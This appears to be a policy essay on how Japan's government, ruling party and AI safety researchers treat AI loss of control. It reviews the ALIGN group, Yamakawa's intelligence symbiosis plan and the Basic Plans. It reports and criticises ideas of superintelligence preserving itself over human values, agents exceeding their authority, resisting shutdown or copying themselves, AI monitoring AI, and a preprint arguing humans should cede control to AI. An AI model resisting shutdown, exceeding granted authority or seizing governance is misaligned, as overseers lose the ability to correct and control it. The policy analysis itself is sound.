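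In slides for a June 2024 talk, *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan*, Takahashi (2024) gave the group's founding date as September 2024. The group already had about 100 active members in its online workspace, so it was evidently active before its formal start. Takahashi wanted to make alignment a normal part of public discussion, research and policy in Japan within eighteen months. He said the country had paid relatively little attention to long-term risks and had few alignment researchers, which he called a missed opportunity for the only G7 member in Asia.

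Takahashi's interest predates ChatGPT. He served as an expert on the communications ministry's draft guidelines for AI research and development in 2017, and he presented the original Japanese version of *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) at a conference of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence in 2018. So years before ministers spoke about these questions, the government was in contact with at least one researcher who took them seriously.

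Foreign groups helped build the field. In March 2023 Araya and Conjecture, a company led by Connor Leahy, held a two-day meeting in Tokyo with a grant from the Long Term Future Fund. According to the announcement, *Japan AI Alignment Conference*, the organisers wanted to explain the control problem to Japanese researchers and introduce Western researchers to Japanese ideas about safety. AI Safety 東京 had started two months earlier and runs a weekly seminar. The first talk in ALIGN's online series was by Dan Hendrycks, founder of the US-based Center for AI Safety, on catastrophic risk (*ALIGN Webinar #1 Dr. Dan Hendrycks on the history of CAIS*).

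These groups also have some contact with the state. At a symposium celebrating ALIGN's founding, representatives of J-AISI, the government's safety institute, and the AI Governance Association, an industry body, said they wanted to work with ALIGN, according to Shoka Kadoi, who writes online about AI safety in Japan. This was a modest result, but it gave alignment researchers a link to J-AISI, which tests AI for the government.

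### Living with AI that people can't control

Takahashi and his colleagues want to control more capable AI. Yamakawa, an AI researcher, has spent several years working on what to do if that fails. According to his online profile, he worked at Fujitsu Laboratories, founded the Dwango AI Laboratory and once edited the journal of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence.

His 2023 preprint with Yutaka Matsuo contains the most radical version of the idea. Yamakawa and Matsuo argue that humans compete for resources as their numbers grow, can't quickly improve their own brains, and have weapons that could destroy the biosphere. Digital life forms, they argue, could share designs, create new individuals only when needed, and coordinate their use of resources. They therefore propose a "life revolution" in which humans hand control of powerful technology to a society of AI agents. They treat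 the survival of information as the common goal of all life, so in their view humanity would live on partly through its information and activities.

Matsuo, who now chairs the Expert Panel on AI Strategy, helped to write a version of the argument for loss of control. If the strategy contains little about the risk, that is not because he was unaware of the argument. His chairing the panel does not show that its members share the preprint's conclusion, and his summing-up in April 2026 was about relations with other countries, the roles of Japanese institutions, and policy tools such as laws and subsidies.

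Yamakawa's later work is less drastic. In 2024 he proposed a field called post-singularity symbiosis, which looks for ways to improve people's survival and welfare on the assumption that they can't control superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) as they wish (Yamakawa, *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches*). Yamakawa, Hayashi and Okamoto (2024) warned in *Toward the Post-Singularity Symbiosis Research* that superintelligence might put its own preservation above human values. Yamakawa (2025) then proposed the "Benevolent Convergence Hypothesis" in *Proposing a Vision for the "Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement"*, suggesting that advanced AI may arrive at benevolent values under certain conditions.

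In June 2025 Yamakawa turned the research into a public campaign with *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto*. It argues that one-sided control may stop working as AI becomes more general and autonomous, and that diverse intelligences, including humans and AIs, should live together and protect one another's well-being. At a meeting in Tokyo that July he set out four parts of a plan, as described in AI Alignment Network's *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report* (2025):

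- **Emergent machine ethics:** technology that guides AI systems to form ethical rules of their own that are favourable to people.
- **An AI immune system:** AI systems that watch for rogue ones and restrain them.
- **A mutual benefit treaty:** an international framework for joint defence by humans and AIs.
- **Resilient human organisations:** decentralised groups that AI systems trust, which would help manage a move from human-led to shared and finally AI-led government.

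At the same meeting Hitoshi Matsubara, who has long worked on AI for shogi (Japanese chess), argued that AI can be a tool and a partner at once. He traced his view to *Astro Boy*, Osamu Tezuka's story about a robot who lives among people. When shogi programs began to challenge professional players, researchers received threats. Now that the programs are far stronger than any human, professionals study with them, and the champion Sota Fujii has brought the game more attention than ever.

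The campaign became a permanent part of ALIGN on 1 January 2026, with a council that includes philosophers, a legal theorist, neuroscientists and business people, according to AI Alignment Network (2026).

### Objections to symbiosis

One reader of the manifesto objected that equal coexistence with superintelligence would still require people to solve alignment or control, because otherwise the AI would eventually do something catastrophic. Another replied that the manifesto implies spending more on alignment, and that coexistence need not be equal. On this reading, symbiosis is a fallback for AI that is neither fully aligned nor fully hostile. This is the most defensible version of the idea, but the announcement describes humans and AIs pursuing well-being "on equal terms".

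If Yamakawa and Matsuo are right that an advanced AI system tends to abandon the goals people gave it, people have little reason to trust it to keep the treaty. The treaty would have to depend on something the AI still needed from people. Asked what humans could offer, Yamakawa pointed to the robustness and redundancy that biological societies have developed over long periods, which AI systems could learn from. But a system that had learned this would no longer need humans to teach it.

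His own research suggests a better source of leverage over AI. Yamakawa (2024) estimated that AI systems might need more than a century to sustain themselves without people, who mine the metals, build the chips and repair the power lines. This dependence would give AI systems a practical reason to keep people safe. However, he based the estimate on the general knowledge of language models, and found that human help could greatly shorten the period. Companies are already working hard to automate factories, so people may lose this leverage just when they need it.

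The plan's final stage is also hard to accept as a safety measure. AI-led government could permanently take away humanity's ability to shape its future, even if the AI were kind. Yamakawa can reply that humans governing alone may destroy themselves. In a later talk he named this as one of two major risks, alongside AI escaping control (AI Alignment Network's *The 2nd Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*). The choice depends on which danger seems greater, and voters would have to be asked.

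Supporters don't claim that symbiosis is certain to work. A similar proposal from outside the Japanese campaign, *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025), concedes that superintelligence is not guaranteed to live in harmony with people. Participants at the Tokyo meeting also acknowledged that symbiosis looks unrealistic to anyone who expects AI to overtake humans very quickly.

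Some of the campaign's practical advice is useful to a ministry whether or not machines make good partners. The meeting's participants proposed stronger cybersecurity, faster work on defensive technology and transparent government that stops power from concentrating in a few hands. AI systems that monitor other AI systems could help too, though a monitor built on the same model as the system it watches might share its faults.

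### AGI in the ruling party's white paper

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke to the Liberal Democratic Party's AI subcommittee in October 2025. On 17 March 2026, the party also heard from Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, in a session on the arrival of AGI and what it could mean for Japan. The white paper quotes Legg on the scale of the coming change to society, but the party used his account mainly to argue that Japan should adopt AI faster.

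The party also mentions AGI in a safety recommendation, which calls for the communications ministry to lead international talks on when to audit especially powerful models that could threaten society, and on how to contain them if they do. This is the closest the white paper's chapter on trust comes to a plan against loss of control. It doesn't specify what containment would involve, such as isolating a model or shutting it down, or who could order it. The party wants Japan to host an AI summit in fiscal 2028, which would be one place to settle those questions.

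Other proposals deal with parts of the problem:

- The Financial Services Agency and the Consumer Affairs Agency should study cases in which an agent exceeds the authority its user gave it. The party presents this as consumer protection, alongside fraud and misinformation.
- A new commission should consider rules that vary with an AI system's level of autonomy.
- People should be able to compare what different models maximise and which values they put first. The party proposes this to protect national autonomy, but it would also help testers find unintended goals.
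- The Cabinet Office should keep examining whether operators of AI that is especially important to society should report on their safety arrangements.

The chapter on trust does not use the terms "loss of control" or "superintelligence". It warns that malfunctioning agents could endanger lives, property and national security. Its most detailed examples of dangerous autonomy both involve hacking. One is the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to find vulnerabilities. The other is a spying operation that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which AI carried out most of the attack. People directed that operation, so it is evidence about AI's autonomy and speed, but not about AI pursuing goals that nobody intended.

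### What the expert panel said, and the answers

At the April 2026 meeting, Yosuke Okada, chief executive of the AI company ABEJA, said that AI's development was reaching a point of no return. He asked the government to consider requiring that AI, not people, ensure safety. His proposal is similar to Yamakawa's immune system, and it addresses the problem that people can't check an agent's work as fast as it acts. But if the law required one AI system to supervise another, the government would still need to know whether the supervisor was reliable.

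Kimi Onoda, the minister for AI strategy, closed the meeting by thanking members for their suggestions and listing work in progress, including an increase in J-AISI's staff. The minutes record no reply to Okada's warning or to Harayama's warning about systems beyond human understanding.

On 26 June members came closer to discussing who can stop an agent. Miho Naganuma of the electronics company NEC said businesses were now deciding, each on its own, exactly when a person steps in and who has final responsibility. She asked the government to set out its position early. Hiroaki Kitano of Sony said it was time to move from "Human-Centric AI" to an "AI-Centric Society", according to the Cabinet Office. He meant redesigning institutions around what AI can do, not obeying it, but the phrase departs strikingly from the human-centric principles that Japan adopted in 2019.

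This time Matsuo responded by announcing a new working group on AI rules, citing growing risks from AI and cybersecurity. Onoda said the technical, social and security risks were becoming more complex and serious, and promised to keep reviewing the AI Promotion Act and to take part in international discussions on governing high-performance AI.

The minutes of the two meetings do not contain the terms AGI, superintelligence or loss of control. The members treated the subject as a matter of supervision, liability and skills. That approach suits companies that need to know who is responsible when an agent orders the wrong parts, but it is less suited to a system that keeps running after the responsible person has told it to stop. Ministers used blunter language, first at the AI Strategic Headquarters in September 2025 and then in Takaichi's remarks of November 2026.

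### What sceptics say

Many sceptics regard AI as a tool. Matsubara said some researchers hold this view strictly, and participants at the Tokyo meeting noted that it is the official position of AI companies. If AI is only a tool, the person using it is responsible, and existing law on negligence and product safety can deal with most accidents. This is a good way to assign blame, but it doesn't show that the user can stop the AI.

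A second objection is that the danger is remote. Yamakawa himself accepts that superintelligence may take more than 100 years to perfect, that humanity may decide to halt its development, and that someone may find a way to control it. These possibilities weaken the case for preparing a treaty with machines. They are a weaker objection to preparing for an agent that copies itself to a server its owner doesn't know about, because that would not require superintelligence. The nearer danger is also smaller, though, so supporters of planning shouldn't use its likelihood to argue for measures designed for the larger one.

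Businesses worry about the burden of new rules. In written comments for the April meeting, Naganuma said companies were already improving their own safeguards, and asked the government to separate risks specific to AI from ordinary cyber risks so that rules would not overlap or become excessive. Masaya Mori of the advertising group Hakuhodo DY argued that AI changes too fast for people to insist on faultless solutions, and that they should start using systems and treat them as permanently unfinished. Mori's advice is sensible for software whose errors people can reverse, but it suits an agent that controls a power grid poorly, because the operator may not get a chance to improve the next version.

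The most awkward objection for Japan comes from inside ALIGN. Hayashi (2025), in *AIアライメントの新たな地平*, said that only the companies and governments trying to build AGI seriously consider alignment, and that the work was happening in San Francisco or between Beijing and Shanghai. He said Japan lacked the capacity to build AGI and was concentrating on domestic governance and gathering information from the United States. A sceptic could conclude that Japan should leave planning against loss of control to others.

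That conclusion goes too far, because Japanese companies decide what a foreign agent can do inside their systems. The power company can restrict the agent to the test copy, keep the controls for cancelling its passwords out of its reach, and practise running the grid without it. The state could require these precautions of every operator of critical infrastructure. They would not prevent an AI system from escaping a laboratory in California, but they would limit the damage in Japan, whether the cause was a hacker, a programming mistake or a goal that nobody intended.

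## How much room the strategy documents give each risk

The Social Principles of Human-Centric AI (2019), the guideline on appropriate AI that the AI Strategic Headquarters adopted in December 2025, and the two AI Basic Plans contain a good deal about false information, creators' rights and cyberattacks. Together they contain one reference to CBRNE terrorism and none to AI systems that people can't stop. An official who wanted to make power companies keep an AI agent away from its own password controls would therefore have no passage about that risk to cite.

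The table uses the five steps from mentioning a risk to committing to act on it: the risk is named (1), defined (2), assigned to a lead body (3), given staff or money (4) and covered by a legal duty (5). Laws count if parliament had passed them by the time the document appeared. A dash means the document doesn't mention the risk.

| Document | Misinformation | Copyright | Jobs and growth | Cyber and CBRNE misuse | Loss of control | Extinction |
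|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Principles (March 2019) | – | – | Growth: 1 | Security in general: 1 | – | – |
| Guideline on appropriate AI (December 2025) | 1 | 1, 2, 5 | Jobs: 1; growth: 1, 5 | Cyber: 1, 2, 5 | – | – |
| First AI Basic Plan (December 2025) | 1, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | Jobs: 1, 3; growth: 1, 3, 4, 5 | Cyber: 1, 2, 3, 5 | – | – |
| Second AI Basic Plan (July 2026) | 1, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | Jobs: 1, 3; growth: 1, 3, 4, 5 | Cyber: 1, 2, 3, 5; CBRNE: 1, 3 | – | – |

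The 2019 row is based on the document's seven principles and its stated aims. Copyright does better in the table than an illustrator would expect because the Copyright Act defines and forbids copying, although it doesn't protect style. The 2 for cyberattacks is based on criminal law, and the 5 is based on the 2025 cyber defence law.

Growth is the only column with a 4. Both plans rely on existing subsidy schemes for companies that adopt AI, and the AI Promotion Act requires the cabinet to make a plan to promote the technology. A footnote in the July 2026 plan also gives the public and private investment expected by fiscal 2040: 23.1 trillion yen for AI built for particular industries, 10.5 trillion for AI in robots and other machines, and 68 trillion for related semiconductors. (The English version wrongly attributes all three sums to semiconductors.) These sums are expected rather than budgeted,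 but no measure against a severe risk has even an expected sum.

The table omits the AI Strategies of 2019 and 2022 and the Integrated Innovation Strategy of 2024, so an early reference to severe risk in one of them would change some of the dates below.

### Human survival as a problem for AI to solve

The Japanese text of the Social Principles, from the Cabinet Office (内閣府), links the "survival of humanity" (人類の存続) to environmental damage, widening inequality and the exhaustion of resources, not to AI. It presents AI as a key to solving these problems and Japan's own, such as ageing, labour shortages and rural depopulation.

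The Cabinet Office's English version lists the seven principles as human-centricity, education, privacy, security, fair competition, innovation, and a combined principle of fairness, accountability and transparency. Only security is obviously relevant to severe harm, and a bank could meet that principle by protecting its customer records. Nineteen days after the government adopted the principles, 内閣府's *「人間中心のＡＩ社会原則」及び「ＡＩ戦略2019(有識者提案)」について* (2019) summed up their purpose as using AI for people's happiness without depending on it too much.

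Excessive dependence (過度な依存) is the longest-lasting concern in these documents. It reappears in the guideline and both plans, but its meaning has widened. In December 2025, Yoshimasa Hayashi, the communications minister, applied the phrase to Japan's reliance on foreign generative AI, according to Cabinet Office (内閣府) minutes. In the July 2026 plan, it covers both people's reliance on AI to think for them and a country's reliance on one foreign supplier. Ministers responded to national dependence with an "AI Sovereignty" programme ranging from minerals to software, and to individual dependence with research into psychological effects and a commitment to avoid dependence that leads to shallow thinking.

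Neither meaning matches Takaichi's use of "loss of control". But dependence could gradually lead to it, because a society that could no longer run its hospitals without AI would find it very hard to switch the AI off. The plans do not make this connection.

### Guardrails in 2023, a footnote in 2025

In May 2023, the month of the G7 summit in Hiroshima, the AI Strategy Council published its provisional points on AI. The council wanted to promote AI but also called for "guardrails" (ガードレール) against its risks, according to an economy ministry official's slide deck (飯野 2024, *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について*). The term could apply to a chatbot that insults customers or to a model that helps terrorists, so using it does not by itself commit anyone to addressing either risk.

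The AI Guidelines for Business appeared in April 2024, after the G7 had agreed on the Hiroshima code. Under the guidelines, developers of the most advanced systems should follow the code, which covers mass-casualty weapons, offensive hacking and models that copy themselves. Japan's soft law therefore covered severe risks by 2024, though in the G7's wording.

The December 2025 guideline was supposed to become the centre of Japan's framework. In the Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters' *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* (2025), ministers sorted the risks of AI into three kinds:

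- **Technical:** misjudgements and hallucinations, which are plausible but false outputs.
- **Social:** false information, bias, crime, excessive dependence, infringement of privacy and property rights, environmental damage and economic instability, including loss of employment.
- **National security:** "risks such as cyberattacks".

They added that unknown risks may emerge. The only risk they called "serious" was the spread of AI-generated false information, and they asked developers and companies to work on watermarks and other ways to recognise it.

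Some passages come close to addressing loss of control. Under the principle of human-centricity, a human should make the final decision on "the scope and conditions for utilizing AI". This covers where people use AI, but not whether they can stop it afterwards. A company could follow the principle when it lets an agent manage its servers, and still find that the agent ignored an order to stop. Another passage says developers should prevent "unintended operations or malfunctions", which could include this kind of failure, although the phrase comes at the end of a sentence about false and biased outputs.

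Under security, ministers wanted to reduce the risk of "unanticipated AI behavior or shutdowns caused by malicious manipulation". The danger here is that an attacker could stop a system that should be running. Ministers did not consider the opposite failure, in which a system keeps running when it should stop. They did advise operators to plan how to keep services going during a system failure, which would help with both problems because a hospital that can manage without its AI can more easily turn it off.

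The guideline covers weapons and self-copying models only indirectly, through a footnote that cites the Hiroshima code as an example of the international norms companies should use. Another footnote recommends internal and independent external testing, including red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. This advice closely follows the code's wording on testing but omits its list of dangers to test for, so a developer who read only the guideline would not learn to test whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent.

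### The first AI Basic Plan

In a ten-minute meeting on 19 December 2025, the AI Strategic Headquarters approved the first plan and the guideline as drafted. In the Cabinet Office (内閣府) version of the plan put before ministers that day, one passage headed "responding to risks" (リスクへの対応) lists nearly the same risks as the guideline. It concludes that these risks make people anxious, so the government has to dispel that anxiety if it wants people to try AI.

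If the plan's risk policy is meant to reassure potential AI users, that would explain much of what it leaves out. Such a policy would focus on risks users already know about, such as deepfakes and leaked personal data. It would have less reason to cover the risk of a model escaping its developers' control, since few people in Japan were avoiding chatbots for that reason.

Six of the plan's measures deal with risk within Japan. They cover studies of AI misuse (such as deepfakes), guidelines, AI-aided cyberattacks and fraud, the use of AI for security, the safety institute J-AISI, and tools against false information. A single measure, under the National Police Agency, covers both cyberattacks and fraud. The plan does not mention CBRNE weapons or 高性能AI (high-performance AI) as dangers.

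The Cabinet Office's one-page English *Summary of "Japan's AI Basic Plan"* gives a fair idea of how much room the plan devotes to each risk. Four of its sixteen policy bullet points fall under governance. One of the four covers the infringement of people's rights and interests, the only harm mentioned among them, and the other three concern J-AISI, the guideline and international cooperation.

The first plan was more specific about J-AISI's staffing than the July 2026 plan. In the first, ministers promised to roughly double the staff immediately and used the British institute as their benchmark, with more than 200 people and an initial budget of £100 million. In the second, they promised to "expand staffing" but gave no number. Critics could check whether ministers kept the first promise, but it doesn't earn a 4 in any single column of the table because J-AISI evaluates models for many risks.

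### The July 2026 plan in two languages

The second plan's English text keeps the three kinds of risk but replaces the examples. The technical risk is now "large-scale failures caused by chains of malfunctions", the social risks are "the blurring of the locus of responsibility" and effects on employment, and the national security risk is "autonomous cyberattacks". Neither the plan's account of the risks nor its governance measures mentions loss of control or extinction. The Cabinet Office's (内閣府) Japanese draft doesn't contain the term for loss of control (制御の喪失) in those passages either, so its absence from the English is not a result of translation.

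The new examples all involve AI agents. For example, a wholesaler's agent might misread a stock figure and order ten times too much rice. The supplier's agent might then cancel other deliveries to fill the order, and a haulier's agent might send its lorries to the wrong region. Supermarkets across a prefecture could run short, and nobody could say which company was to blame. This would be a large-scale failure caused by a chain of malfunctions, though each company could still have switched its agent off.

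The three categories make loss of control easy to miss. "Technical" covers systems that break, and "national security" covers people who attack. An agent that works well but pursues a goal nobody intended fits neither. Takaichi later placed loss of control under national security.

The word 制御 (control) appears at least five times in the Japanese draft, each time as something that engineers build or the country needs, such as control functions in model design or "technical controls such as guardrails". Ministers were therefore already funding controls on a small scale without describing the failure that would make them necessary. This is better than nothing, since a mechanism that stops a faulty agent might also stop a disobedient one. But an engineer who expects only faults may not consider whether the agent could disable the mechanism.

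The English version makes the plan look more concerned with frontier models than the Japanese does. It uses "highly capable frontier AI" where the Japanese draft has 高性能ＡＩ, which means "high-performance AI". It also renders high-performance AI chips as "highly capable frontier AI semiconductors", which suggests that the translators replaced one phrase with the other throughout. "Frontier" implies the few best models in the world at a given moment, whereas 高性能 could also cover a strong model that is two years old and free to download. The broader term may suit a security ministry better.

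Other differences between the draft and the English version may reflect officials' priorities. The draft mentions deepfakes in its account of recent harms and again at the start of the governance section. Both mentions are missing from the English, either because ministers cut them before adoption or because the translators left them out. The measure on Project YATA-Shield also gained a clause between the two versions, on strengthening cyber defence with high-performance models.

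### Ten measures under "responsible agile governance"

The plan's measures are a better guide than its introduction to how much weight it gives each risk, because each measure has a lead body. The Cabinet Office text lists ten measures under the heading "responsible agile governance".

| Measure | Lead | Main risk it serves |
|---|---|---|
| i. Faster studies under the AI Promotion Act; constant review of the act | Cabinet Office | All |
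| ii. Rules for AI agents in government; guidelines on rights | Cabinet Office | Infringement of rights |
| iii. Information on incidents and technology, pooled at the AI Strategic Headquarters | Cabinet Office | All |
| iv. Response to AI-aided cyberattacks, fraud and terrorism, including CBRNE | National Police Agency | Cyber and CBRNE misuse; fraud |
| v. Project YATA-Shield | Cabinet Secretariat | Cyber misuse |
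| vi. Stronger cyber defence using high-performance AI | Cabinet Secretariat | Cyber misuse |
| vii. Model evaluation and technical controls, centred on J-AISI | Cabinet Office | All |
| viii. Tools to recognise AI-generated content | Communications ministry | Misinformation |
| ix. Safety of young people | Children and Families Agency | Harm to young people |
| x. Advice and complaints services for victims | Cabinet Office | Harm to individuals |

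Three of the ten measures concern defence against hacking, and one of these also covers weapons. YATA-Shield, by far the longest measure, involves twelve government bodies. CBRNE terrorism gets a few words in a measure that also covers fraud. One measure concerns misinformation, and none is mainly about loss of control. A later part of the plan, on how society should change, covers employment, payments to creators and the imitation of voices.

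Governance takes up only slightly more of the second plan than of the first. In the parts on using, developing and governing AI, six of the first plan's 44 numbered measures (14%) are on domestic risk, compared with ten of 61 (16%) in the second. Counting measures is a crude method, because it gives the safety of young people the same weight as YATA-Shield, but the count doesn't support the idea that risk came to dominate the strategy in 2026.

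The plan has no separate measure for loss of control, but its general measures partly cover it. If a ministry found that an AI agent had ignored an order to stop, measure iii would give the AI Strategic Headquarters a reason to collect the report. Rules for government AI agents under measure ii could require a way to switch them off. J-AISI is also to evaluate high-performance AI to help deter events that threaten national security, so it could test whether models resist shutdown.

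However, ministers did not trust general measures for the risks they cared about. They named cyberattacks, fraud, CBRNE terrorism and false information, and gave each a lead body. The general measures allow work on loss of control but don't assign it to anyone. An overworked official at the Cabinet Office, which leads five of the ten measures, can neglect it and still carry out the plan.

### After Hiroshima and Bletchley

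The first plan shows little sign that the agreements of 2023 changed how the cabinet wrote about AI. Ministers adopted it two years after Japan accepted the Hiroshima code and the Bletchley Declaration, and nineteen months after the Seoul statement on models that evade human oversight. Cyberattacks are the only danger in the plan that resembles those in the summit texts. The wording on weapons did not appear in a cabinet plan until July 2026, nearly three years after the Hiroshima code.

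The summits did coincide with changes below the level of the national strategy. The business guidelines adopted the code in 2024. In February 2025, ten months before the first plan, the study group behind the AI Promotion Act listed loss of control in its table of risks. A cabinet minister mentioned loss of control at the headquarters that September.

Loss of control dropped out somewhere between the advisers and the cabinet. The documents don't explain why, but the design of the system suggests a reason. The AI Promotion Act is meant to promote AI, and officials wrote the plan to carry it out. The study group had also left further work on weapons and cyberattacks to the security ministries, which would explain why those risks got so little space in December 2025. That doesn't explain the omission of loss of control, which the group had not passed on to any ministry. The group's table also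 listed no existing law for loss of control, which probably worked against it, because a risk with no law usually has no ministry to argue for it when officials circulate a draft.

### After Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and the cabinet adopted the second plan fourteen weeks later. The model may have prompted some of the new wording, but not any changes that had already begun before 7 April.

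In the first plan, ministers had already stated that they intended to revise it every year for the time being. Takaichi's order of 19 December 2025 for a fuller version did not mention dangerous models.

On the same day, the digital policy arm of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party published an emergency proposal on J-AISI. The proposal called for developers around the world to commission the institute to test their frontier models before release, and for stronger testing for cyberattacks. According to a Cabinet Office (内閣府) discussion paper, the government's working group on J-AISI met on 18 February, 5 March and 30 March 2026, so work on evaluating frontier models was under way before Anthropic announced Mythos. The party's proposal is the clearest early sign that someone near the government was thinking about frontier models by that name (フロンティアモデル).

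The draft plan's passages on agents probably owe more to the Liberal Democratic Party (自由民主党) than to Mythos. The outline of the party's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026) describes AI as moving "from a mere tool to an actor that executes" (単なる道具から、実行する主体へ). The draft plan similarly describes AI as moving from a tool to an actor (主体) that can take on decisions and carry them out. The outline dates from April, the month of Anthropic's announcement, but the party had heard from Shane Legg in March. Companies were also using agents, and the first plan had already listed them as a new technology. Ministers would very likely have worried about chained malfunctions and blurred responsibility even without Mythos.

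There is a strong case that Mythos led the second plan to say more about cyberattacks. The first plan has one shared measure on AI-aided crime and a general remark that attacks using AI were becoming a new problem. The second adds two cyber measures, led from the Cabinet Secretariat, and a warning about AI agents that find unknown flaws, build an attack and correct it as they go. YATA-Shield exists because of Mythos. The government had already warned about AI-aided attacks in its December 2025 cybersecurity strategy, so some stronger wording was likely even without Mythos, but probably not a measure involving twelve government bodies.

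The reference to CBRNE terrorism is harder to explain. Mythos alarmed ministers because of its hacking ability, not because of weapons. The police may have added a category they already used for terrorism. The security ministries may have finished some of the study the advisers had left to them, or officials may have copied the term from foreign safety frameworks. CBRNE terrorism entered the plan without a definition and without the public debate that preceded the cyber measures.

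The changes of 2026 therefore have several causes, and Mythos accounts mainly for the largest change. Japanese officials took terms for severe risk from the 2023 summits and used them in guidelines and advisory papers. Mythos, a hacking model, gave ministers a reason to act on one part of that risk. Neither the summits nor Mythos led the cabinet to include loss of control in a plan. When Takaichi used the term in November 2026, she went beyond a plan that her own cabinet had adopted less than four months earlier.

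## Why extinction arguments have had little effect in Japan

Takaichi's November 2026 remark about loss of control was much milder than the warnings from people inside American laboratories. In 2023, hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the risk above 10% within ten years.

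People in Japan could easily have heard the argument. In AFP's *AI researchers warn superintelligence could threaten humanity*, written from Tokyo that week, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, explains that if a future AI system decided people were obstructing its goals, it could use robots to make and spread new pathogens, or talk people into a nuclear war. Russell also said that current systems pose no such danger and that for the next year or two he worries more about human misuse, so a Japanese minister could agree with him and still plan against misuse first.

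### What "little effect" means

At least one party in the Japanese parliament makes a version of the extinction argument. On 1 October 2026, Communist members submitted a demand to the government, *「AI開発」に関する政府への申し入れ* (2026), warning that frontier AI could escape human control and deal a catastrophic blow (破滅的な打撃) to human society. They asked Japan to press the United States, China and other countries developing frontier AI to pause or ban its development, and to start talks on a treaty with inspections. An editorial in the party's newspaper, Akahata, went further the same day and said AI could bring humanity to ruin. The party's chair, Kazuo Shii, had called for an international agreement in August, before Coxon resigned.

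The party is small and in opposition, and its demand also covered job cuts, data centres and AI in the command systems of the Self-Defense Forces. On the day the demand appeared, Takaichi told a growth council that deploying high-performance AI was "essential" to her strategy and ordered an action plan by the end of the year, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Compile Action Plan for Spreading AI Use*.

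Parliament as a whole came closest to addressing extinction risk in April 2025. When a lower house committee passed the bill that became the AI Promotion Act, it attached a resolution asking the government to promote research on AI alignment. The upper house's resolution has the same clause. The clause covers ethics and values as well as goals, so it could apply to how politely a chatbot replies as much as to a system that resists shutdown. In the next clause, members told officials to give full weight to the benefits of AI as well as to minimising risk.

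Superintelligence came up in parliament on 8 October 2026 as a question of terminology. Takaichi was asked whether Japan should rename AI "superintelligence", as President Trump prefers, and she said it should still be called AI for now, according to *是AI是SI，高市早苗跟特朗普“唱反调”* (2026), an account of a Kyodo report in the Chinese newspaper Economic Daily.

None of the government's main strategy documents mentions extinction by AI, and even the study group that listed loss of control wrote only of social disorder. The argument is heard a little in parliament and appears in the press, but it has had no visible effect on policy. It may have had an indirect effect, because fear of extinction helped bring about the 2023 Bletchley summit, and Japan accepted the wording on control from the Bletchley and Seoul summits.

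### The need for automation

The most common explanation is that Japan is short of workers, so its government sees AI as a remedy and is reluctant to consider slowing its development. According to the prime minister's office, when Takaichi presented the second AI Basic Plan in July, she chose work in which AI could ease the labour shortage as one of three areas for concentrated investment. Hiroaki Kitano of Sony told the expert panel in June that AI would keep replacing people, but that the shortage might make the effect milder in Japan than elsewhere and even give the country an advantage, according to Cabinet Office minutes.

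The labour shortage explains why ministers are keen on AI, but it is a poor explanation for their silence about extinction. A care home that can't find staff needs scheduling software and perhaps a machine to lift patients, not a system more capable than every human. A government could use today's models as widely as possible and still ask the United States and China to stop building stronger ones. The Communist members of parliament took roughly this position, since they acknowledged hopes that AI would relieve the shortage.

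The public doesn't seem to find the labor shortage reassuring either. *AI Pessimism in Japan*, published by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in March 2026, cites surveys in which Japanese workers were very anxious about losing their jobs to AI, especially younger workers and those on non-standard contracts. If the shortage had eased people's fears about AI in general, it should have eased their fear of losing their jobs first.

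### No frontier laboratory at home

People took the warnings of September 2026 seriously because they came from insiders. Coxon had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so he was hard to dismiss as someone with no experience of frontier models. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic as millions of people learned that leading researchers routinely give numerical estimates of the risk.

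Japan has capable AI companies, but people who resign from them cannot warn about the next frontier model from firsthand knowledge. Many people in Japanese policy also expect the country to remain a user of AI models built elsewhere. Kenji Kushida of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that building on global platforms "seems inevitable" and that Japan should become good at using them. People who think this way see extinction risk as a matter for those who build the models.

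There are two pieces of evidence against this explanation. The first is that Japanese leaders have met insiders who signed the extinction statement, yet extinction arguments have still had little effect. Fumio Kishida, then prime minister, received Sam Altman in Tokyo in April 2023, a few weeks before Altman signed it. The ruling party later hosted Dario Amodei and Shane Legg, who had both already signed it.

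At the United Nations in September 2026, Finland and Norway promoted a joint statement calling for international management of AI safety, and the leaders of more than twenty countries signed it, according to Akahata. Neither Finland nor Norway has a frontier developer, so a government can evidently act without one, although extinction arguments may get more attention in countries that do.

### Friendly robots and worried people

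Foreign writers often say that Japanese people grew up with stories about kindly robots while Westerners grew up with stories about murderous ones. The Japan Times introduces a Japanese researcher's case for partnership with machines by contrasting "The Terminator" with a view of machines as valued colleagues. Hitoshi Matsubara, a Japanese scientist, drew on the same idea when he appealed to *Astro Boy* at the symbiosis meeting in Tokyo.

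Not all Japanese fiction about AI is reassuring, though. In the 1995 animated film *Ghost in the Shell*, a program that officials built for espionage becomes self-aware and escapes them. If robot stories made people comfortable with AI, surveys should show it.

| Survey | Who answered | Question (paraphrased) | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG, 2023 | People in 17 countries | Can you use AI safely under current rules and laws? | Yes: Japan 13%, United States 30%, Germany 39%, China 74% |
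| KPMG, 2023 | People in 17 countries | Does AI need regulation? | Yes: Japan 77%, United States 67%, Germany 65%, China 56% |
| Ipsos, 2024 | About 1,000 people in Japan, among more than 23,000 adults in 32 countries | Will AI improve your life and society in the next three to five years? | Little confidence in Japan, much more in China |
| Ipsos, 2026 | People in 32 countries | Has AI significantly changed your daily life? | Yes: Japan 45% |
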